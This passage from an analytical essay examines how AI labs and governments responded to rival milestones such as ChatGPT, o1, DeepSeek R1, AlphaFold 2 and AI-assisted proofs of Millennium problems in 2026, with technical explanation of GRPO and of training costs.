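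The focus on ChatGPT did not last much longer. In March Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told staff to concentrate on coding and business customers and not be distracted by "side quests", according to Quartz. This time the stated reason was the success of another competitor, Anthropic. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business* quotes Simo as saying the company was "very much acting as if it's a code red", but she saw little point in declaring one for everything. By December 2026 executives were telling staff to treat revenue as their "North Star" because they were worried about growth before a planned stock market listing, according to *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026).

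Google's position also changed several times that year. Its chatbot had 900 million regular users by May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了* (2026) ("Why is Gemini suddenly good again?") reports that in August the research firm SemiAnalysis described DeepMind as no longer a frontier laboratory. That autumn, Google released four Gemini 4 models in under 50 days. When the lead changes this often, a rival's latest model is weak evidence of who will be ahead six months later.

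### What a company builds and when it releases it

| | Google after ChatGPT | OpenAI after Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First new chatbot or model open to the public | Bard, after 111 days | GPT-5.2, after 23 days |
| Had work begun before the alarm? | Yes, years before | Yes, months before |
| Later changes | Merged laboratories; the Gemini models | Postponed advertising resumed; more work on coding and business tools |

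Both companies responded first with something already well under way, because a new model takes many months to design, train and test. Simo said that GPT-5.2's release date was not directly connected to the code red, although the extra people and attention had helped. In the first few months, an alarm mainly changes what a company releases and which existing projects it finishes.

Over a year or more, alarm at a rival's product can change what a company builds. After ChatGPT, Google combined its two laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and Hassabis redoubled the work on language models. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, returned to help with some of the technical work. It is hard to know how much of this ChatGPT caused. Both laboratories had trained very large language models before November 2022, so a successor of some kind was coming anyway. The alarm more plausibly explains why they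 pooled their effort on a single model for Google's products. OpenAI also changed what it built when it turned towards coding in 2026, but it attributed the change to Anthropic's success, not to Gemini 3.

Competition does not always speed up a release. In July 2026 Google reportedly delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro because the model had missed internal coding goals (Pal, 2026, *Google’s next Gemini upgrade might not arrive as soon as expected*). A company in a close race has a commercial reason to meet performance goals like these. It has a weaker reason to hold back a product that performs well but is less safe than the company would like.

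### Is demand information just more information?

ChatGPT gave Google information about demand as well as motivation. Unlike news about feasibility or method, information about demand doesn't help a company build a chatbot, and a company can act on it quickly only if it already has a chatbot or can soon make or buy one. Google already had LaMDA, so the information was relevant almost entirely to its decision about whether to release a chatbot.

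Information about demand can't explain all of Google's reaction. If Google had discovered the same demand through a private trial of LaMDA, no competitor would have been taking its users. To see why that matters, suppose, using invented figures, that Google expected a chatbot to earn it 20 but cost it 30 in lost search advertising and damage to its reputation. It would lose 10 by releasing the chatbot, so it would wait. If a private trial raised the expected earnings to 28, Google would still lose 2, so it would still wait.

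Now suppose that a competitor's chatbot will cost Google 25 in lost advertising if Google does nothing. Releasing its own chatbot still leaves Google 2 worse off than before, but that is better than losing 25, so Google releases it. With these figures, competition changes the decision, but better information about demand does not. If the trial had raised expected earnings to 35, the information alone would have been enough to justify the release.

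ChatGPT's popularity both revealed the demand and created the competition, so Google's accounts can't show exactly how much each contributed to its response. The timing suggests that competition mattered a good deal. Google announced Bard on the eve of Microsoft's event, before the product was ready for the public, which made sense as a reply to a competitor but did nothing to help Google learn what users wanted. OpenAI's alarm over Gemini 3 in 2025 is easier to classify as a response to competition, because more than 800 million people were already using ChatGPT every week and OpenAI already knew that people wanted chatbots.

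## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1: an existence proof and a published recipe

OpenAI had published most of ChatGPT's training method before it released the chatbot. It revealed much less about o1, which it announced on 12 September 2024. Before o1 answers a question, it writes a *chain of thought*, a long series of intermediate steps. Rivals could learn from o1 mainly that this long reasoning works. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released a similar model called R1, with open weights and a description of its training from which rivals could learn how to produce such reasoning.

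### What OpenAI showed and what it kept back

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, while its predecessor GPT-4o solved 12 per cent. Charts in the post showed that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training by trial and error that rewards good outputs. Accuracy also rose as the model spent longer thinking about each problem. These results suggested that a developer could improve a model's reasoning with more compute, either during training or when the model was in use.

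The post therefore revealed a rough method as well as a result, which makes it an idea hazard in Bostrom's terms. It did not describe the algorithm, the rewards or the training data. OpenAI also hid o1's raw chain of thought and showed users a summary. It wanted to be able to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable, but did not want users to see that reasoning. It also cited "competitive advantage", which the software developer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from training their models on o1's reasoning.

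### What DeepSeek already had

DeepSeek had published R1's main algorithm seven months before o1 appeared. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and used it to train a small model on about 144,000 mathematics questions. The model's answers were limited to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and a second model, trained to score answers, graded them.

For R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, DeepSeek raised the limit on answer length to 32,768 tokens and later to 65,536. It also replaced the scoring model with automatic checks and started from a far larger model. OpenAI's charts gave any developer a good reason to try longer answers, so o1 may well have influenced the decision to raise the limit, but DeepSeek has not explained when or why it did so.

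Some of DeepSeek's early attempts failed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes trying to reward individual reasoning steps, but the steps were hard to define and to check for correctness. DeepSeek also tried a tree search inspired by AlphaGo, but a piece of text can continue in vastly more ways than a board game can, and DeepSeek could not train a value model good enough to guide the search. Reinforcement learning on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME.

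As in Wiener's argument, o1 would have given a team with these results a reason to keep trying. But the failures have no published dates, so some or all of them may have come before o1.

One experiment suggests that DeepSeek might not have needed the encouragement of o1. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning alone to train Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had released in August 2024. The trained model solved 22.3 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's tuned version. DeepSeek's wording could mean that it ran the experiment before o1 came out, or only that Alibaba released its model before then. At least some of the testing took place after o1's release, because it used problems from the February 2025 AIME.

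The speed of the work does not settle how much DeepSeek learned from o1. DeepSeek released a preview of R1 in November 2024, about ten weeks after o1, and in December the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described using an R1-series model to improve another model's reasoning. Ten weeks would be very short for a project that began from nothing, but R1-Zero's training run took only about eight days, so a team that already had the algorithm, the chips and a strong model could have done a lot in that time. Most likely, o1 made DeepSeek more confident in long reasoning, and perhaps more eager to pursue it, but did not teach it the algorithm.

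### How R1 learned to reason

R1-Zero began as V3-Base, a language model that DeepSeek had trained to predict text but not to hold a conversation. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the prompt told the model only to reason first and then answer. For each problem, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program checked each final answer against the known solution, or ran the model's code on a set of tests, and gave a reward for a correct result. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network as the judge, because the model can learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes.

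GRPO then compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If an attempt earns a reward r, its *advantage* is

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem, only one is correct, and we ignore the reward for format. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If three of the four had been correct, each correct attempt would have had an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A correct attempt therefore gets a larger advantage when correct attempts are rare. If all four are right or all four are wrong, no attempt scores above or below the mean. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a later variant of GRPO that leaves such problems out.

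The training procedure next adjusts the weights to make attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Let ρ be the new probability of an attempt divided by its old probability. GRPO tries to maximise

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With A = 1.73 and ε = 0.2, raising ρ from 1 to 1.2 increases this quantity from 1.73 to about 2.08, and raising it further gains nothing. The limit stops one lucky attempt from changing the model too much. DeepSeek used a very loose limit for R1, with ε set to 10, because a tight one threw away much of what the model could learn. A small additional penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a recent version of itself.

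PPO, an older algorithm, uses a second model about as large as the one being trained to estimate how good an attempt is. GRPO saves memory and computation by using the group's average score instead.

Over 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly went back to check its work, although nobody had given it examples of doing so. DeepSeek drew attention to an "aha moment" after about step 8,000, when the model began to write "wait" much more often. The score and answer length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length limit, so the change was not entirely spontaneous. V3-Base had also seen a great deal of mathematical reasoning in its original training data.

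R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went through four further stages:

1. It collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and a language model rewrite them in a readable style, and trained V3-Base to imitate them.
2. It applied reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and trained V3-Base on the whole set.
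4. It finished with more reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

DeepSeek compared the results with OpenAI's models in January 2025. Later models have far surpassed all of these scores.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (% solved) | 9.3 | 79.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 49.9 | 75.7 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
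| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 759 | 2,061 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults fixed (%) | 38.8 | 48.9 | 43.2 | 49.2 |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because o1 was difficult to use from mainland China. R1's training data might also have included discussions of older problems. On the 2025 AIME, held after R1's release, R1 solved 75 per cent of the problems and o1 solved 80 per cent. R1 was therefore close to o1 in mathematics, though perhaps slightly behind.

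### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI's answers?

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. When *Nature* reviewed its paper that year, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that some web pages it had used to train V3-Base contained many answers written by those models.

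Those web pages are unlikely to explain R1's reasoning. DeepSeek gives V3-Base's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before o1 came out. If that is right, any OpenAI answers on those pages came from older models, which were poor at this kind of mathematics. OpenAI also never showed users o1's raw reasoning. DeepSeek could still have trained R1 on o1's final answers or summaries, and outsiders can't rule this out because DeepSeek has not released its training data.

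Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure DeepSeek had not used OpenAI's examples. But he thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found DeepSeek's denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". The replications are good evidence that DeepSeek did not need to copy o1, but they do not show whether it did.

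DeepSeek's experiments show why OpenAI might have worried. After DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 47.0 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems. When DeepSeek instead trained the same model on 800,000 examples generated with R1, it solved 72.6 per cent. The small model gained more from R1's written reasoning than from reinforcement learning. OpenAI had withheld o1's reasoning and its training method, while DeepSeek let anyone generate as much of R1's reasoning as they liked.

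### What the quoted costs cover

News reports often put the cost of DeepSeek's models at about $6 million or $294,000. The first figure is for V3, and the second is for the additional training that produced R1. Both assume that each Nvidia H800 chip rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
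| V3: later training as a chatbot | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

R1 was built on V3-Base, so its full training cost includes the first two rows and comes to about $5.86 million. That total covers only the final runs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explicitly leaves out earlier research and experiments, and the R1 figure leaves out trials on a smaller model with different chips. Neither figure includes salaries or the price of thousands of chips.

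The figures are plausible for what they cover. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict that V3 would need about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compared V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 30.84 million chip hours, 11 times as many, on better chips. Most of that difference comes from V3's design as a *mixture of experts*, a model divided into many parts of which only a few process each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, whereas Llama 3.1 uses all of its 405 billion, also 11 times as many. The design was several years old, but DeepSeek refined it and made it work unusually well at this size.

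In one sense, $294,000 was the more relevant figure for a rival, because DeepSeek had released V3-Base's weights and anyone with enough hardware could start from that model without paying to train it.

### Who used the recipe

Within days of R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect for about $30 of computing. Their small model learned to check and revise its answers to a number puzzle, a much easier task than competition mathematics. Reinforcement learning for a full-sized model cost far more. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists it at $530,000 for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model with 456 billion parameters, which took three weeks on 512 H800 chips. MiniMax used its own algorithm, so M1 is not a strict replication of R1, but it suggests that DeepSeek's cost was not a fluke.

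GRPO had been public for eleven months before R1, and *Reasoning Curriculum* attributes its popularity partly to R1's success. Sun thought R1 might have inspired almost all the reinforcement learning research on language models in 2025 up to September. Researchers had little reason to choose GRPO over other algorithms until they saw it produce a leading model. In the decision model, the 2024 GRPO paper lowered c, and R1 later raised p for the same method.

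People had also downloaded the R1 model itself 10.9 million times from Hugging Face by September 2025, according to Scientific American. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*) that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand".

### The market takes fright

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, erasing nearly $600 billion of its market value. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, investors worried that cheaper models could threaten the dominance of Nvidia and other leading AI companies. Developers who needed fewer chips for each model might buy fewer overall.

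Yet DeepSeek had published V3's cost a month earlier, and R1 itself had been available for a week. By the day of the fall, DeepSeek's chatbot had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Investors seem to have reacted to public attention as much as to new facts. They later came to doubt their first interpretation, and Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion that July. Cheaper models can increase demand for chips if people use the models much more.

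The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" the day before the fall. The next day, President Trump said it should be a "wake-up call" for American industry, though he also welcomed a cheaper way to build AI. The comparison with Sputnik is only partly right. American companies already had reasoning models, just as the Army already had a rocket, so they knew such models were possible before R1. But DeepSeek published its method, which the Soviet Union had not done with its rocket.

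### What companies had already decided

heise online's *Deepseek-R1* reports that R1 caused crisis meetings at competing companies. At Meta, according to The Information, four groups studied DeepSeek's work, including how it had kept costs down and what data it had used. Meta had been the leading American developer of open-weight models, so R1 threatened its position more directly than OpenAI's or Google's. When Meta released Llama 4 that April, it used a mixture of experts for the first time in the series. But less than eleven weeks had passed since R1, so Meta had probably chosen the design earlier, perhaps with DeepSeek's previous models in mind.

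Several of the largest decisions that seemed to answer DeepSeek were already under way.

| Decision | Date in 2025 | Connection with R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft plans to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in one financial year | 3 January | Came before R1 |
| OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announce Stargate, with up to $500 billion for data centres | 21 January | Came a day after R1, but construction in Texas had begun in 2024 |
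| Meta plans to spend $60–65 billion on equipment and buildings | 24 January | Came after R1 but before the fall in share prices |
| OpenAI releases o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model | 31 January | OpenAI had announced the model in December |
| Meta raises its plan to $64–72 billion | 30 April | Meta cited more data centres and dearer hardware |
| OpenAI releases open-weight models called gpt-oss | 5 August | Sam Altman had called for a new policy on openness soon after R1 |

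American companies were already expanding their plans for data centres before they heard of R1, and they spent more after its release, although an efficient rival might have persuaded them to spend less. Alarm about R1 may have prevented cuts that some investors would have liked.

The best evidence that R1 changed a decision is OpenAI's release of gpt-oss. OpenAI had not released the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Less than two weeks after R1 came out, Altman said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. Meta had released strong open models for two years without producing this change. But R1 may have strengthened an argument that people inside OpenAI were already making. R1's openness probably led OpenAI to release more of its work. ChatGPT's success had the opposite effect on Google, which began to publish less.

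### Did R1 show that export controls had failed?

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues that V3 showed American controls on chip sales cannot completely prevent a country from developing models close to the best. It also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that money had never been the problem but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Opponents of the controls could therefore cite DeepSeek's results, while supporters could cite Liang's complaint.

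R1 is a poor test of the export controls, because it was trained on H800s, which complied with the first version of the rules. It mostly shows that those rules left a gap, not how Chinese companies would manage once the chips became outdated.

The restrictions may also have given DeepSeek a reason to be efficient. The H800 had slower links to other chips, and DeepSeek's engineers scheduled V3's training so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them. But any company paying for thousands of chips would want to keep them busy, so DeepSeek might have done much of this anyway.

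Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3's cost was roughly in line with the steady fall in training costs. He thought that efficiency made export controls more important, because a company that can do more with each chip gains more from having many of them. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and benefits if DeepSeek has fewer chips, but the argument does not depend on that. It assumes that extra compute keeps producing better models, as OpenAI's charts for o1 suggested.

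American policy on chip exports was inconsistent after R1. The Biden administration had issued sweeping new rules on 13 January 2025, a week before R1's release, and the Trump administration withdrew them in May. The Trump administration also began requiring licences in April for sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, then agreed in July to grant them. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200. This inconsistency suggests that R1 did not persuade the government either that controls were essential or that they were useless. Concern about DeepSeek probably contributed to the April restriction, but Nvidia's lobbying and trade negotiations with China created pressure to loosen controls.

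### Cheaper models and a richer DeepSeek

By 2026 DeepSeek and its American rivals were competing on price. On 22 September OpenAI released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, at half the promotional prices of their predecessors, according to 金融界's *DeepSeek迎来最强对手* (2026) ("DeepSeek meets its strongest rival"). Luna cost $0.10 per million input tokens, less than DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash even at off-peak rates. Luna scored 37 on a broad index of ability, compared with 39 for V4.1 Flash. The same day Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 5.5, priced 20 per cent below Opus 5.

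The timing of these cuts does not show that DeepSeek caused them. OpenAI and Anthropic were also competing with each other, and Xiaomi had just released another cheap model. The average price businesses paid had been falling since March, from about $1.15 per million tokens to about $0.68 in September. American technology shares closed at a record high on the day of the cuts. Investors had feared in January 2025 that cheap AI would ruin these companies, but twenty months later a much longer fall in prices did not alarm them.

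DeepSeek continued to give away its methods. On 20 October 2026 it released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models for large numbers of users, according to 证券时报's *全线拉升，DeepSeek重磅宣布* (2026) ("Shares surge as DeepSeek makes a major announcement"). Rivals can learn from such software how to serve a model cheaply, which they could not learn from R1's weights alone. Many Chinese AI shares rose by their daily limit that day. But China's industry ministry had announced that it was drafting policies to bring AI into manufacturing, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to DeepSeek.

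DeepSeek changed course more than most of its competitors. It had long refused outside investment, but in May 2026 it raised about $7 billion, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek冲刺IPO，“AI四小强”的估值都要重算了* ("DeepSeek rushes towards a stock market listing"). By November it had raised 105.5 billion yuan, roughly $15 billion, in a second round led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL, 钛媒体's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* ("Liang Wenfeng comes down from the mountain: what is DeepSeek looking for?") reports. The second round was about 2,500 times the $5.86 million cost of the final training runs for R1 and its base model.

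## AI milestones that moved few rivals

People remember DeepSeek's R1 partly because share prices fell and competitors held crisis meetings. But we can't tell how often rivals react from cases that are remembered for the reaction. Suppose that fourteen of twenty demonstrations are televised and that rivals respond to five, all of them televised. Anyone who studied only those five might conclude that television caused the responses. But rivals didn't respond to the other nine televised demonstrations, so only 36 per cent of the televised ones drew a response.

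Six AI results from before ChatGPT help correct this bias. None is known to have led a government to start a crash programme, although several prompted companies and research groups to respond.

| Milestone | What it showed | Who responded | Time until a comparable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, May 1997 | A computer could beat the world chess champion in a match | Makers of chess programs | Nine and a half years |
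| Watson, February 2011 | A computer could beat champions at a quiz in ordinary English | Few direct imitators | No clear date |
| AlexNet, October 2012 | A neural network could recognise objects in photographs far better than earlier programs | Google, Baidu, Microsoft, DeepMind and most research groups in the field | About a year |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | A language model could write several coherent paragraphs | Nvidia, Microsoft and two researchers from Brown University | Six months |
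| GPT-3, May 2020 | A much larger model could pick up new tasks from a few examples | Huawei, Naver, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and others | About a year |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | A neural network could predict the shapes of most proteins accurately | University laboratories, and later companies | Under seven months, with lower accuracy |

### Two victories for IBM

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. Its 480 special-purpose chips examined up to 200 million chess positions a second. Any large computer maker could have built a competitor, and many governments could have paid for one, but hardly anyone tried. The closest hardware response was Hydra, a machine financed from Abu Dhabi, which easily beat the British grandmaster Michael Adams in 2005. The following year the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, on an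 ordinary PC. It examined about 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's top speed. Better software and faster chips made this possible, and both would probably have come without Deep Blue.

Many observers doubted that success at chess would carry over to other tasks. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at Go. It took less than nineteen, but Hut was right that Deep Blue's approach wouldn't be enough for Go.

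Watson, also from IBM, beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* on national television. It collected possible answers from a large store of text, scored each one with many tests, and buzzed in when the best one scored high enough. IBM had published an outline of the method in 2010. Some later products looked like responses to Watson but were already under way. Apple released its voice assistant Siri eight months after the broadcast, but it had bought the company behind Siri in 2010.

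IBM promised great things for Watson in medicine and committed $1 billion to a Watson division in 2014. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson-based adviser for doctors and then shelved it, and in 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health data business. The companies that ignored Watson seem to have judged it about right, so failing to react to a demonstration is not always a mistake.

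### AlexNet and the auction for its authors

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered their program, AlexNet, in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses per picture. All of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. AlexNet was a *convolutional network*, which detects the same small patterns in every part of an image and combines them into larger ones. Researchers had used such networks since the 1980s, but the Toronto group trained a much larger one on 1.2 million pictures, using two gaming graphics cards for less than a week.

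Companies reacted within two months. The journalist Cade Metz recounts in *Genius Makers* (2021) that Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid by email for a company that had no product and consisted of the paper's three authors. Google won with $44 million. Baidu opened its deep learning institute in January 2013, a few weeks after losing. The bidders wanted practical skill that the published paper left out, and they wanted to keep that skill from each other.

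Governments did very little for more than four years after AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest. In March 2017, Canada, where AlexNet was built, published what is usually counted as the first national AI strategy. That April, the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used similar networks to analyse drone video.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI at first withheld the largest version of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, for fear that people would use it to produce spam and disinformation. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released a model of the same size that they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Nvidia announced a model more than five times as large the same month. Withholding the weights did little to delay similar models, and the publicity may even have attracted imitators.

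GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. Someone could type three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, and GPT-3 would usually translate it with no further training. OpenAI described the design in a paper but kept the weights private and sold access to the model.

The 2021 responses to GPT-3 came from companies and institutes that already worked on language models. Naver, South Korea's main search company, had its own market to serve and said its model was trained on 6,500 times as much Korean text as GPT-3. The Beijing Academy had government backing, so its Wu Dao models were partly a state response. Huawei's largest model had 200 billion parameters but was trained on only about 40 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3, so parameter counts make the rivals look closer than they were.

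GPT-3's release in 2020 provoked nothing like the emergency at Google that followed ChatGPT two years later. ChatGPT used a descendant of GPT-3, and the biggest change was how many people could see it. In 2020 developers had to join a waiting list, and most of the public encountered GPT-3 through articles or inside other companies' products. The later model was also better at following instructions, so wider exposure may not fully explain the difference in Google's response.

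### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. In CASP, a contest held every two years, teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score is the average of the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. A prediction with 80, 95, 98 and 99 per cent within those distances would score 93. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, far ahead of every other entrant.

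DeepMind outlined its approach at the contest's conference but did not publish the full method or the code until July 2021. By June, Minkyung Baek, David Baker and colleagues at the University of Washington had posted a description of RoseTTAFold, which used related ideas and closed most of the gap with DeepMind's system. An expert group could get that far knowing only that the approach worked and roughly how.

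Those who might have feared AlphaFold 2 included pharmaceutical companies, which had an interest in protein shapes, and Tencent and Microsoft, whose teams had lost to it. But DeepMind soon put hundreds of thousands of its predicted structures online for free, so most of them could use its results.

### A rumour about fluids, and then Riemann

One rival company's documented response to AI's mathematical results of 2026 followed a rumour instead of a demonstration. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million reward. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI system solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in finite time.

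Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of how its work on the Navier–Stokes problem began. On 1 September, OpenAI heard that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It set a large team of agents to work on all the open ones, and they solved Navier–Stokes about 88 hours later. The rumour turned out to be about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related problems for almost a year and had made a breakthrough on 15 August.

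This is close to Wiener's idea that knowing an answer exists is half the work. Willison estimates that the effort would have cost about $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's best available model, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what its internal model costs to run. If a solution were worth $100 million to the company in publicity (an invented figure), the attempt would make sense at any chance of success above 15 per cent. A rumour could easily raise OpenAI's estimate of its chances above that level. But OpenAI also credited a big improvement in its own model, so it might well have tried the same problems within weeks anyway.

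OpenAI may have received more than the rumour, because Alpöge and Buckmaster had put their drafts into its coding tool. OpenAI denied seeing their work or looking up their data, but said it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. It also pointed out that the two proofs differ significantly.

The exchange continued in both directions. On 20 November, as Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, and Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns an extended version of the sum

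1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Apart from the negative even integers, every zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part of exactly ½, which limits how far the count of prime numbers can deviate from its expected pattern. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

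*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Alpöge's own timeline, which begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends 41 days later. OpenAI's result and Alpöge's proof both draw on the work of the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who had found a simpler way to prove a version of the hypothesis in another setting. OpenAI's published result seems likely to have helped a researcher at its competitor, though the timeline does not establish how much.

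Work announced soon after a milestone isn't always a response to it. Within hours of Alpöge's news, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a different draft proof of more than 900 pages, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. The news may have hurried the announcement, but it can't have prompted the work, because Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months before. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo says the draft is far from ready.

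The proof changed some people's beliefs. Williams reports that skilled forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Mowshowitz cites betting markets in which the chance of an answer before 2028 to P versus NP, also a Millennium problem, rose from 5 to over 50 per cent in about a week. Mowshowitz thinks that was an overreaction, partly because the old price had been too low.

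It is too early to say whether the proof changed anybody's budget, because it was only fifteen days old on 5 December. Stalin and Google each reacted to earlier shocks within about three weeks, but a slower response could still be months away. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, likens the proof to Move 37, AlphaGo's most celebrated move. The comparison records one mathematician's impression and isn't evidence of what ministries or boards will do.

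### When the mathematics reached encryption

Governments reacted sooner to a more practical use of the same abilities. In a joint statement of 2 December, the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency) and two other offices said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current encryption. They linked these discoveries to the models' success on unsolved mathematical problems, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. A cryptography researcher quoted in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* called such a warning "quite rare".

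*Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) reports that eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's call after private briefings. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later (Anthropic, 2026).

The move was already under way. President Trump had signed an order in June with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The discoveries therefore explain the new haste better than they explain the policy. There is also little reason to credit the Riemann proof, which came only twelve days before the warning. Anthropic and OpenAI had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models and reported them privately.

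Outsiders can hardly judge how serious the weaknesses are. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) wrote that the civilian standards agency had named no affected algorithms and that, as Soghoian understood it, the people who knew more were sworn to secrecy.

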